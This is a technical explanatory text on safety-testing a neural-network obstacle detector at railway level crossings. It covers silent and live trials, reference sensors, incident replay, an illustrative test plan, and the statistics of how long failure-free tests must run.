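Live use tests the whole chain, from the camera to the signal and the people who respond to it, but it makes human agreement harder to interpret. If a signaller confirms every output and almost always agrees with the network, the network may be right or the signaller may have stopped checking. *Generating Real‐World Evidence* gives the same warning about clinicians who review a model's risk scores. One remedy is for the signaller to record a judgement before seeing the network's output.

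Beginning with silent running makes sense because the railway can then reject a poor network before any train depends on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends starting the same way with a frozen medical model, then studying how often users override it or accept its output uncritically. But medicine has no standard procedure for a railway to copy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such tests in health settings, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reported that hospitals ran them very differently.

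A third arrangement is to build a separate test installation. Network Rail's *Giving you more efficient and reliable level crossings* (2025) describes a trial crossing at Ganton in Yorkshire, next to the existing one, where engineers could test a new crossing controller without interrupting trains or road users. This suits a controller, which responds to electrical signals, but would suit a camera less well because there would be no ordinary road users for its neural network to detect.

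### Precautions during live use

The most direct precaution is a second protection system, such as existing radar or a signaller with a video screen. The control program lets the train proceed only if both the network and the second system report "clear". For example, if the network misses one object in 1,000, the second system misses one in 100, and their errors are independent, both will miss about one object in 100,000. If the second system misses every object that the network misses, the combination still misses one in 1,000, the same as the network alone. The plan must therefore include reasons to expect the two systems to fail under different conditions.

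A second system can also distort the delay results, because either system can hold a train. The recorder should log which system held each train. Otherwise the project team may blame the network for delays that the radar caused.

Lower speeds give the driver a better chance of stopping in time. The braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the rate of deceleration. At an illustrative deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train needs about 550 metres to stop from 100 km/h but only about 90 metres from 40 km/h, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. A driver who can see 200 metres ahead could stop in time only at the lower speed. But slow trains may keep the barriers down longer, and they shake the camera mast less, so tests at low speed don't fully represent normal service.

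Staff on site can stop a train, help someone off the crossing, and describe afterwards what happened. Their presence may also make road users more careful, which would reduce the number of demands during the tests.

Some tests are too dangerous to run with the normal equipment. *A System for Train Condition Monitoring and Structural Health Assessment* (2026) describes 197 runs over objects on a private test track, including a bicycle, a shopping cart and a concrete block. The team used a freight wagon for experiments that safety rules did not allow with their other test vehicle. For selected objects, they ran the same test with both vehicles to separate the effect of the object from that of the vehicle. At a crossing, staff could place dummies and vehicles between the barriers while the line is closed to trains.

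### How a dangerous failure comes to light

When a network reports an obstructed crossing as clear, there is usually no accident. The person walks off, the train passes, and the log records a normal closure. To find these failures, the project needs a reference truth, which is the best available record, from a source other than the network, of what was on the crossing.

One source is a set of reference sensors. Each type of sensor has its own weaknesses. The table lists these, based mainly on Rail Engineer's survey of detection methods.

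| Reference sensor | Likely errors |
|---|---|
| Video camera | Misses objects in fog or darkness; may confuse a box with a small child |
| LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light | May react to fog; loses performance when the glass is dirty |
| Induction loop in the road | Misses pedestrians; may miss vehicles with high axles or little steel |
| Strain gauge in the road surface | May miss small children |
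| Radar | May miss small people; ignores some light materials by design |

The evidence on how well radar detects children is mixed. A project summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, states that the radars then in use could not meet a British requirement to detect children over eight, so crossings also needed lasers. A Rail Engineer article written with help from a radar supplier describes newer radars that can detect children in any position. Both accounts come from people promoting a sensor, so a project should measure what its own radar can detect.

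If the project judged the network against a radar that misses small children, it could overlook cases where the network also fails to detect the same children. Both would report "clear", and the project would count the closure as a success.

Suppose that 10,000 closures each have an object on the crossing and the network misses 20 of these objects. Its true miss rate is one in 500, twice the illustrative limit of one in 1,000. The reference finds 99 per cent of the 9,980 objects that the network detected, but only 8 of the 20 that it missed, because the other 12 were in thick fog. The reference therefore finds about 9,888 objects, 8 of which the network missed. The measured miss rate is about one in 1,240, so the network appears to pass.

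Human labelling can correct some sensor errors. A labeller who watches video from before and after the closure may see a cyclist enter the crossing and not leave, even if no single picture shows the cyclist clearly. But labellers get tired, especially when almost every closure is empty. Operators watching live may also miss someone trapped inside the closed barriers, as a later Rail Engineer article about a laser detector notes. Labellers should not see the network's output, and at least two should judge the difficult cases. If they work only from the network's own pictures, they will miss many of the same things it does, so a second camera at a different angle is worth the expense.

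If a project saves time by labelling only the recordings of closures at which the network and the reference sensors disagree, labellers will not find objects that all of them missed. Checking a random sample of the remaining closures helps a little, but labellers who check one in 20 have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing any particular shared failure.

Later checks use drivers' reports, signallers' logs and records of emergency braking. These can reveal failures that every sensor missed, but mostly those that frightened someone or caused damage. Logs can also mislead about what was there. *The silent trial*, a study of a model for a kidney condition, judged the model against the decision to operate and acknowledged that this could vary with patients' preferences and surgeons' judgement. Similarly, a signaller may have held a train for an unrelated reason.

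Staged objects avoid much of this uncertainty because the staff know exactly what they put on the crossing. They also let the project test the reference itself by counting how many of the objects the radar and the labellers find in fog or at night. However, *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025), a study of a self-driving shunting locomotive, warns that tests with chosen obstacles are incomplete and that objects nobody considered may still cause errors.

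### Recording and replay

EPSF requires that investigators be able to replay an incident, so the project must keep the exact parameters, program and settings. Preferably, it also keeps a spare computer of the same type, because small differences in rounding between processors can change the output when a score is close to the threshold.

The project must also choose where to record the input data. EPSF names three possible points: directly after the sensor, during any data processing, and just before the model. The applicant must justify the choice. Suppose a program crops each picture before passing it to the network and mistakenly cuts off one edge of the crossing. The project could reproduce the network's output exactly from a recording of the cropped pictures, but it would need the original pictures to see why the network missed an object at that edge.

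Each record should therefore contain:

- the original pictures, without any compression that the network's own input did not have
- the time, the camera settings and the checksums of the program and parameters
- the network's score, the threshold, the output and the time it took
- the state of the barriers, the signal and any approaching train
- the data from the reference sensors, and any faults

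The project should keep this record for every closure, because dangerous failures are among the closures that the network reported as clear. The storage is affordable. At ten 6-megabyte pictures per closure, the illustrative crossing would produce 6 gigabytes a day, or about 2.2 terabytes a year.

EPSF also distinguishes between a full investigation and a quick check after an accident. The quick check has to establish whether the component may be to blame and whether to suspend all identical systems. The duty holder needs its own access to the recordings and replay equipment for this check, since it may have to decide before the supplier's specialists arrive.

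### Judging events and closing the tests

During the tests, people from the duty holder and the supplier should meet regularly to judge events. For each event, they can secure the recording, replay it and compare the output with the reference truth. The cause may be the network, the camera, the surrounding equipment or a mistake in the reference. They should write down the reasons for each decision, particularly any decision not to count an apparent dangerous failure. In live use, the railway should return to its previous method of checking the crossing as soon as it suspects such a failure, without waiting for the meeting.

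Under NEN's text of the standard, the technical safety report must show that the project completed the tests successfully under operational conditions. If tests take place after the first edition of the safety case, the project adds evidence from these later tests in an update. For a learned component, a useful report gives the number of closures and objects in each set of conditions, the missed objects and false alarms, the measured errors of the reference, and any time when the recorder was not working. In Switzerland, the independent expert for the first installation checks the tests.

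Some of the operating conditions in the closing statement become safety-related application conditions, which are rules the user must follow for the safety argument to hold. The standard requires each one to be linked to a hazard and addressed to a particular recipient. For example, "Clean the lens every three months, to prevent missed objects" gives the maintenance team a specific task and the reason for it, whereas "Keep the lens clean" is too vague. A provisional approval might let the network make decisions in daylight while a signaller continues to check the crossing at night, until the railway has collected enough night-time evidence.

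### An illustrative test plan

The following plan for the level crossing example follows the Swiss list. All its sites, periods and figures are invented.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Item under test | Network version 1.0 with frozen parameters; checksums, threshold, camera and computer as intended for service; list of validation pictures it got wrong |
| Place, extent and duration | Silent running at ten crossings for at least one year, or longer if the statistical calculation requires it; about 365,000 closures a year, some 180 with an object. Then three months of live use at two of the crossings |
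| Responsibilities | Infrastructure manager runs the tests and can stop them; supplier maintains the equipment; outside team labels the recordings |
| Dependencies | Barrier controller, street lighting, tree cutting, radar, LiDAR and a second camera |
| Tests and criteria | Ordinary closures, plus staged objects by day, at night and in fog. Missed objects within the calculated limit; at most one false alarm per 200 clear closures; every output within one second |
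| Failures and malfunctions | In live use, a missing or late output holds the train; staff log every fault and keep the recording |
| Protective measures | Silent running: no connection from the network's output to the control program. Live use: signaller must also confirm that the crossing is clear; trains limited to 40 km/h. Staged objects only while the line is closed |
| Operating rules | Signaller decides before seeing the network's output; technicians clean the lens only as often as planned for service |
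| Changes | No change to parameters or threshold without joint agreement and a written decision on which tests to repeat |
| Results | Labellers check every closure at which the network or a reference sensor reports an object, and one in 20 of the rest; duty holder and supplier judge events every week and report all failed tests |
| Approval conditions | Evidence that the project has met them, submitted with the plan at least two months before live use |

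## Calculating the length of the test period

The illustrative test plan specifies at least one year of silent running, or longer if the statistical calculation requires it. The calculation needs a target, a level of confidence and a rule about failures. Under the simplest rule, the network passes only if it has no dangerous failures during the tests.

### Tests without failures

Suppose a network misses a fraction p of the objects that appear on a crossing, and each demand is a separate trial. The network handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The railway wants the test to be so long that a network at or above the limit for p would probably fail it. If C is the level of confidence, the condition is

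(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so n is about 3/p. Braband and Schäbe use the same rule in reverse. After n correct decisions and no wrong ones, they estimate the probability of a wrong decision as 3/n. This is best read as an upper limit, since the true probability may be much lower.

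At the illustrative crossing, the limit is one missed object in 1,000, so the network would have to detect 2,995 objects in a row. The ten crossings in the plan together produce about 180 objects a year, so the test would take more than 16 years. It would take about 20 months at a hundred crossings and four months at all 500. One year without a miss at ten crossings would show only that the miss rate is below about one in 60.

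For a function that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). The same condition then gives

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

The two formulas are closely related. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* shows that a system that receives K inputs an hour and fails on a fraction p of them has a failure rate of about Kp. Both formulas therefore give a test of 164 years at a single illustrative crossing. This is how long it takes to collect 2,995 demands at one every 20 days, and also how long a failure-free test must run for a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The next section covers when a project should count demands rather than hours.

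The table gives the failure-free test length at 95 per cent confidence.

| Rate to be shown, per hour | Place in the SIL bands | Failure-free hours | Years with one unit | Calendar time with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | upper limit of SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | upper limit of SIL 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 342 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | upper limit of SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,420 | 34 years |
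| 10⁻⁸ | upper limit of SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,200 | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | lower limit of SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁹ | 342,000 | 3,420 years |

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same hours for the first four rates. They also give figures for 99 per cent confidence, which raises the factor from 3 to 4.6 and makes every test about 50 per cent longer. They don't recommend either level for general use, so the duty holder and supplier have to choose one and justify it.

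The last column applies only if all 100 units run day and night with the same frozen model. It also depends on 125 days of testing with 100 units being equivalent to 34 years with one unit, which is doubtful if the 125 days include no winter.

Ladkin and Littlewood add that the project must detect every failure. In the earlier illustrative example, fog hid 12 of the network's 20 missed objects from the reference sensors, so the project could detect only 40 per cent of the misses. A test with no detected failures would have to be two and a half times as long, about 7,500 demands, to support the same claim. The project can make this correction only if it has measured how many misses its reference sensors fail to detect.

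### What 95 per cent confidence means

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, explain that 95 per cent confidence in the classical sense means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5 per cent. The confidence level therefore describes how often the test would pass a bad system. If 20 suppliers each brought a network exactly at the limit, about one would pass by luck.

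The probability that a network that has passed meets the target also depends on how likely it was to meet the target before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent. The Bayesian approach includes this earlier judgement explicitly as a prior, which gives a probability for each possible miss rate. The analyst then updates the prior with the test results.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, found that the classical and Bayesian test lengths differ by only one demand if the analyst starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely. A more informative prior can shorten or lengthen the test considerably, and the section on operational experience covers the evidence such a prior would need.

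On either reading, the network may still fail after passing the test. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating the target as the system's known failure probability, because the true value may be higher. They prefer to ask how likely the system is to complete a given period of service without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a simple formula for this. For someone with no earlier knowledge, the chance that a system with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will run for another t hours without failure is

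t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The formula also works for demands. Suppose the illustrative network has passed its test of 2,995 demands and the railway installs it at all 500 crossings, which produce about 9,100 demands a year. The chance of a first year without a missed object is 2,995 / (2,995 + 9,100), or about 25 per cent. This low figure is consistent with the railway's limit of one in 1,000, which allows about nine missed objects a year across those crossings.

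A record without dangerous failures may be too short to be strong evidence of safety. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) discuss the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate, from rough assumptions about the number of machines and treatments, that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without a dangerous failure before the first incident.

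By the formula above, those hours would support a failure rate no lower than 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, six times the upper limit of SIL 1. An assessor who applied the formula would therefore have refused a SIL 1 claim, despite the perfect record. The faults had been in the software from the start. One appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, a speed that took some practice to reach.

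### Allowing for failures

A failure-free test is the shortest test for a given target, but it also rejects many good networks. A network that misses one object in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of detecting 2,995 objects in a row. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74 per cent, so about one in four such networks would still fail.

A longer test can allow for some failures. Let m be the number of failures that the project would expect from a network exactly at the limit, which is np for demands or λT for hours. For a test that allows one failure, the chance of seeing none or one must be no more than 5 per cent:

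e^(−m) (1 + m) = 0.05

The solution is m = 4.74, compared with 3.00 when the test allows no failures. Adding further terms to the equation gives the factors for two and three allowed failures. The table applies these factors to the illustrative crossing limit and to the first row of the previous table.

| Failures allowed | Factor at 95 per cent | Demands for a limit of one in 1,000 | 100 units, 10⁻⁵ per hour |
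|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2,995 | 125 days |
| 1 | 4.74 | about 4,740 | 198 days |
| 2 | 6.30 | about 6,290 | 262 days |
| 3 | 7.75 | about 7,750 | 323 days |

The network that is ten times better than the limit has a 97 per cent chance of passing the test that allows two failures. The supplier must therefore choose between a shorter test that a good network may fail and one about twice as long that it will almost certainly pass. This calculation can't determine whether a railway should put a network into service after it has missed two people in the test. That question is discussed in the section after next.

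### Fixing the stopping rule

Before testing begins, the parties have to decide when it will end. Suppose they plan for 2,995 demands without a miss, and the illustrative network misses an object on the 2,000th demand. The supplier suggests continuing to 4,740 demands, the correct length for a test that allows one failure. After a second miss, the supplier suggests continuing to 6,290.

Each of these lengths would be right if the parties had chosen it at the start, but using them one after another gives a poor network three chances to pass. For a network exactly at the limit, the chance of passing rises from 5 per cent to 7.6 per cent with one extension and 9.4 per cent with two. The parties can allow for extensions if they include them in the original calculation and make the test somewhat longer.

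Restarting from zero after each failure is worse. As Littlewood and Wright point out, any system will eventually pass if it repeats the test often enough, even if nobody repairs it. A network exactly at the limit has a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 attempts. A safety case that reports only the successful attempt would be misleading, so the plan should require a record of every attempt.

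Littlewood and Wright became interested in the question through a real test of a nuclear reactor's software-based protection system. The utility volunteered to show the regulator that the system would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, the same limit as at the illustrative crossing. This fairly modest target was acceptable because the reactor had other protection, including a simple secondary system that did not use software.

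For 99 per cent confidence, the calculation gives 4,603 demands without failure, and the test required 5,000. The parties agreed that the simulated demands were representative of real ones and that they could tell whether the system had responded correctly to each. The test was separate from the licensing process, which relied on qualitative arguments.

It was difficult to decide what to require if the system failed and the supplier repaired it. Repeating the original test would ignore the evidence from the failure. Littlewood and Wright's rule counts all the demands so far, including the failed one, and raises the required total to about 6,600. If the failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system has to handle about 5,600 more without failure. If it comes near the end of the first test, the system has to handle about 2,000 more.

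Under Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian calculation, the result depends only on the number of demands and failures, so extending the test does not weaken it. Under the classical calculation, extensions raise the chance of passing a poor system, as in the crossing example. The plan should therefore name the calculation method as well as the test length. Littlewood and Wright also assume that a repair adds no new fault, which is hard to defend for a retrained network because retraining may have changed all its parameters.

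### Why tests cannot reach the higher levels

The table of test lengths mostly supports Braband and Schäbe's view that tests or service history can show the required failure rate only at low levels such as SIL 1, but the result also depends on the number of units. With 500 crossings, a railway could demonstrate the upper limit of SIL 2 in about 250 days without a failure. The upper limit of SIL 3 would take nearly seven years, and that of SIL 4 would take 68 years.

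By Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula, someone with no earlier knowledge of a system needs to see it run for 10⁹ hours without failure before there is an even chance that it will run for another 10⁹. They also mention a stricter requirement, for a processor in urban trains to have a probability of failure below 10⁻¹² per hour. One unit would have to run without failure for about 340 million years to show that at 95 per cent confidence.

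They also considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. Finding and repairing faults makes a system more reliable, but each improvement takes longer than the last. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

A development method's good record gives only limited assurance about its next project. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes in five projects, the next project still has a one in seven chance of failure.

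Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software. They considered a system with one chance in 10⁹ of failing during a ten-hour flight, which implies about one failure every 10¹⁰ hours. A team testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, and a team testing 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years.

They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the faults already repaired. For six experimental programs, they projected how many more faults would have to be removed before the software was reliable enough. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the last of those faults would take at least 45,000 years to appear.

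Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli exclude this case because real-time systems such as flight controls receive many inputs a second.

A level crossing looks more promising, since it closes only 100 times a day in the illustrative example. To reach the upper limit of SIL 4, the network would have to detect about 624,000 objects in a row. At a tenth of a second per object, a computer could finish the test in 17 hours. But the railway would need 624,000 separate, correctly labelled recordings of objects on crossings, and collecting them from its 500 crossings would take 68 years. Running the same recordings many times would not help, because a frozen model produces the same output each time.

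Simulated pictures would be much quicker to produce. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that the main doubt then moves to the test equipment and the method of deciding which outputs are correct. For a camera-based function, it is also uncertain whether the network responds to simulated fog as it would to real fog.

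In the same article, Littlewood and Strigini say they meant to show how much evidence each claim needs, so that readers could judge whether it was feasible to obtain for a particular system. They say they never proposed a fixed limit below which no failure rate could be claimed, though other writers had credited them with one, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand.

They also criticise people who cite the infeasibility of testing as a reason to approve critical software without a quantified argument. In their view, a calculation that shows limited grounds for confidence is useful, because the people deciding whether to use the system then know how much risk they are accepting.

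Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, defends quantification on similar grounds. He shows that it is possible in at least one meaningful case but thinks it is unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

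These replies make a good case for doing the calculation, but they do not make a SIL 4 test of the crossing network feasible. The length of the test also does not show that the target is unreasonable. Over 30 years, 500 crossings run for about 130 million hours, so even at 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the railway would have about a one in eight chance of at least one dangerous failure.

### Novelty, complexity and the figures in Annex E

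The formulas do not include novelty or complexity, the two grounds on which the parties are to justify the length of the tests under clause 5.3.12 of EN 50129. A familiar axle counter and a new neural network with the same TFFR would need the same number of failure-free hours. Under the clause, the axle counter could have a much shorter test period.

Design analysis and controlled development can supply the remaining evidence for the axle counter, but they supply much less for a neural network. A supplier who relies on the clause to justify a short test therefore has to show where the rest of the evidence comes from.

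Annex E of the 2018 edition contains figures for hours and years, but they apply to "statistical confidence demonstrated by use", one of the listed techniques for verifying and validating a system. The annex recommends this technique at all four SILs. In NEN's text, the conditions in the accompanying note are an unchanged specification, at least ten systems in different applications, at least 10⁵ operating hours and at least one year of service. The note describes the technique as optional and recommends it where some earlier evidence is missing.

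Ten systems running continuously would reach a combined 10⁵ hours in about 14 months. If they had no dangerous failures, there would be 95 per cent confidence that the dangerous failure rate was below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is three times the upper limit for SIL 1. The same hours would give only 63 per cent confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 0.1 per cent confidence in a rate below the 10⁻⁸ per hour required for SIL 4.

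The 2003 edition recommended more for SIL 3 and SIL 4: one million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment. Schäbe and Braband note that it did not explain these figures. A million hours without a dangerous failure supports a dangerous failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95 per cent confidence. This limit is in the SIL 1 band and is 30 times too high for SIL 3 and 300 times too high for SIL 4.

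Neither set of figures can demonstrate a failure rate at the higher levels. They make more sense as the minimum experience an assessor should take seriously alongside other evidence. Both sets also describe products already in service, so a duty holder should not quote them as a standard length for safety qualification tests.

For the illustrative crossing, novelty is a good reason to test through every season, which takes a year. If the test alone must show a miss rate below one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 164 crossings for that year, with no missed objects. If the railway can equip only ten, the safety case should state that a year with no missed objects supports a limit of about one in 60, and the railway will need other evidence or further protection to make up the difference.

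## Which events count and which conditions they cover

The 3/n rule needs a count of events, and a poor choice of what to count can affect the result more than the choice of confidence level. Counting hours of operation can be misleading for a function that rarely has to act, even though railways set their targets per hour.

### Hours and demands

To support a miss rate below one in 1,000, the illustrative network must detect about 3,000 objects without a miss. At 0.05 such demands per crossing per day, this takes 60,000 crossing-days, or 1,200 days at 50 crossings. In that time the barriers close six million times, and the crossing is clear in all but 3,000 of those closures. The clear closures can be used to estimate the network's false-alarm rate, but not its miss rate.

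Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, leave out such cases for the same reason. In their example, they test a vehicle's stop-sign recognition component only on pictures that contain a stop sign. To show with 99.99 per cent confidence that it misses at most one sign in 500, the component must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 pictures. If one label in 1,000 may be wrong, they assume that every wrong label hides a miss, and the component must then miss fewer than 64.

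Testing 50 crossings for 1,200 days gives 1.44 million hours of operation. Those hours support the right failure rate only if demands are as frequent at the test crossings as at the crossings in service. Suppose the railway tests at 50 quiet crossings where an object appears once in 200 days instead of once in 20. After 1,200 days without a miss, the hours still support a failure rate below about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. But the network has been tested on only 300 objects, which support a miss rate below one in 100. At an ordinary crossing, a miss rate of one in 100 is too high even for SIL 1.

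It is safer to measure the miss rate per demand and convert it to an hourly rate for each type of crossing. IEC 61508 has a similar measure, the probability of dangerous failure on demand. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) explains how to estimate it from how often each kind of demand occurs and an accurate judgement of whether each response was a dangerous failure. The same frozen network can therefore have different failure probabilities at a crossing beside a school and at one on a farm track.

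The project also needs a rule for what makes one demand. Ten pictures of a cyclist during one closure are one demand, because the network has to make only one correct decision. Demands from separate closures can be too similar to count fully. If one resident ducks under the barriers every week, he accounts for 52 of the roughly 180 demands a year at the ten crossings in the illustrative test plan, and those 52 mainly test whether the network can detect him.

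### Why repeated scenes carry less information

The formulas for test length assume that each event is an independent trial, but events at the same crossing share a background, a camera angle and often the same road users. If the network has trouble detecting people against a dark hedge behind one crossing, it may miss several people who walk past the hedge. If it has no trouble there, a sixtieth success adds little evidence to the first 59.

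Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is approximately

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of events at each site and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two events at the same site. Dividing the number of events by the design effect gives the number of independent events that they are worth. If r is 0, every event counts in full. If r is 1, all the events at a site together count as one.

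Suppose the railway records 60 events at each of 50 crossings and r is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95, so the 3,000 events provide as much information as about 760 independent ones. If the component misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if all 3,000 events were independent. The table shows how the limit depends on the correlation and the number of sites.

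| Correlation r | 50 sites with 60 events each | 500 sites with 6 events each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | worth 3,000 events; limit one in 1,000 | worth 3,000 events; limit one in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | worth about 1,890; limit one in 630 | worth about 2,860; limit one in 950 |
| 0.05 | worth about 760; limit one in 250 | worth 2,400; limit one in 800 |
| 0.2 | worth about 230; limit one in 80 | worth 1,500; limit one in 500 |

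A longer test at the same sites doesn't solve the problem. By this formula, 50 sites with a correlation of 0.05 cannot provide more evidence than 50 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000 independent events, however long the test lasts, so a railway that wants more evidence needs more sites.

The formula is only approximate for a test without failures. A fuller calculation requires an assumption about how miss rates vary between sites. If they follow a beta distribution, a common choice for probabilities, the limit in the main example is about 0.2 per cent, which is lower than 0.4 per cent but still twice the permitted rate.

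The supplier also can't estimate r from a test without failures, because every outcome is the same. It could instead use the pictures that the network got wrong in validation, if there are enough of them from enough sites. The network's scores are a rougher guide. If scores for detected objects vary much more between crossings than within them, the project should assume a substantial correlation.

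*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews why software failures cluster. A system's inputs may drift into a region it handles badly and stay there for a while. A first error may corrupt the software's internal state, or the operating conditions may become steadily harder. The paper accepts that assuming independence makes sense for some systems that rarely have to act and whose state and surroundings reset between demands.

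The illustrative network partly fits that description. Demands at a crossing are about 20 days apart, and a network that processes each closure separately retains nothing from the previous one. But the hedge is still there at the next demand, so events at the same crossing can be related. Events at different crossings can also be related, since one bank of fog may cover 30 of them on the same morning.

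Salako and Zhao model dependence with two unknowns, the failure probability and the chance that the system fails again immediately after a failure. They find that in some scenarios an assessor should have less confidence after a test with no failures than after a test with a few. This is because a long run of successes is also what one would expect from a system whose successes and failures come in long streaks, and a few isolated failures would be evidence against such streaks.

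They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system can gain nothing from such a test, because favourable results will eventually lower that confidence. In some of their scenarios, assuming independence still gives cautious claims. However, Salako and Zhao warn in an earlier paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), that ignoring even a slight correlation could, in the worst case, make a claim dangerously optimistic. A safety case for the crossing network should therefore give the limit for several values of r, as in the table, unless the supplier has good evidence for one of them.

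### Staged, simulated and recombined events

Real demands are rare, so a project will want to create more by staging objects under conditions it chooses. Tagiew and Balaji used controlled experiments of this kind to collect 711 measurements of how train drivers respond to obstacles. They recorded the reaction time and the distance to the obstacle for different speeds, obstacle sizes, colour contrasts and train protection systems. A crossing project could likewise vary obstacle size and contrast systematically, which never happens during ordinary closures.

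Staging can't show how often each situation occurs in service, because the staff decide how often to create it. A crew that placed 30 objects a night could match the plan's yearly total of natural demands in six nights. Adding the two totals would be wrong, since the staged events might all involve the same three dummies in dry weather. Events from one night at one crossing also share the site, the light and the props, so their design effect is large.

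Simulation can produce any number of events, including ones too dangerous to stage. Braband and Schäbe describe fitting a model to at least part of the recorded data and using the model to generate new cases. They point out that this approach is weak if the model is unsuitable. One check is to simulate scenes for which the railway already has real pictures and compare the network's scores on the real and simulated versions. If the scores differ widely for ordinary rain, the railway has little reason to trust results from a simulated blizzard.

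Resampling, or bootstrapping, draws new samples at random from the events already recorded. It works well for estimating how much a result might vary by chance, but Braband and Schäbe note that it produces little new knowledge if it uses only the original data. For a test with no misses, it does not measure the uncertainty. Every new sample drawn from 3,000 successes contains only successes, so the estimated miss rate is always zero, even though the true rate may be higher.

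Recombination uses the large amount of data in each event. Braband and Schäbe suggest splitting up sequences of sensor data that describe an object and joining the parts in new ways to describe a new object. At the illustrative crossing, software could cut 60 people out of their original pictures and place each on 50 different crossings, giving 3,000 pictures. Testing with these might reveal that the network misses dark coats in front of dark hedges. But the pictures would still contain only 60 people and 50 backgrounds, and the network might respond to the edges of the cut-outs or to missing shadows.

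Braband and Schäbe consider simulation quite suitable if the project has a good approach, but they warn against inflating the original sample so that it becomes "only nominally larger without bringing in any new test cases". A project could apply this warning by reporting, for every artificial data set, how many pictures it contains and how many separately recorded objects, sites and weather conditions they came from.

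### Coverage and the operational profile

The operational profile describes how often different conditions and inputs occur in real use. A test covers the profile if it includes every condition that matters, and it is representative if those conditions also occur in the same proportions as in real use. The project can choose samples to match those proportions or weight the results later. The table lists the main conditions for a camera at a level crossing.

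| Condition | What it changes | How the tests can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Background, road layout, camera angle | Many crossings of different types, with few events from each |
| Season | Leaves, height of the sun, farm traffic | A full year of ordinary closures |
| Weather | Visibility, reflections, snow on the road | Ordinary closures for common weather, staged objects for rare weather |
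| Light | Shadows, glare, headlamps | Events at all hours, with the position of the sun on record |
| Traffic | Who uses the crossing and how they behave | Crossings near schools, farms and factories as well as quiet roads |
| Object type | Size, shape, colour, posture | Staged objects, including kinds that were not in the training data |
| Sensor ageing | Dirt, scratches, loss of contrast | Some well-used cameras, cleaned only as often as in service |

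*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows with an example why the proportions in a test set matter. A program recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 per cent accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent. Both testers calculated correctly, and either could have reached the German figure by weighting the cat and dog results to match that ratio.

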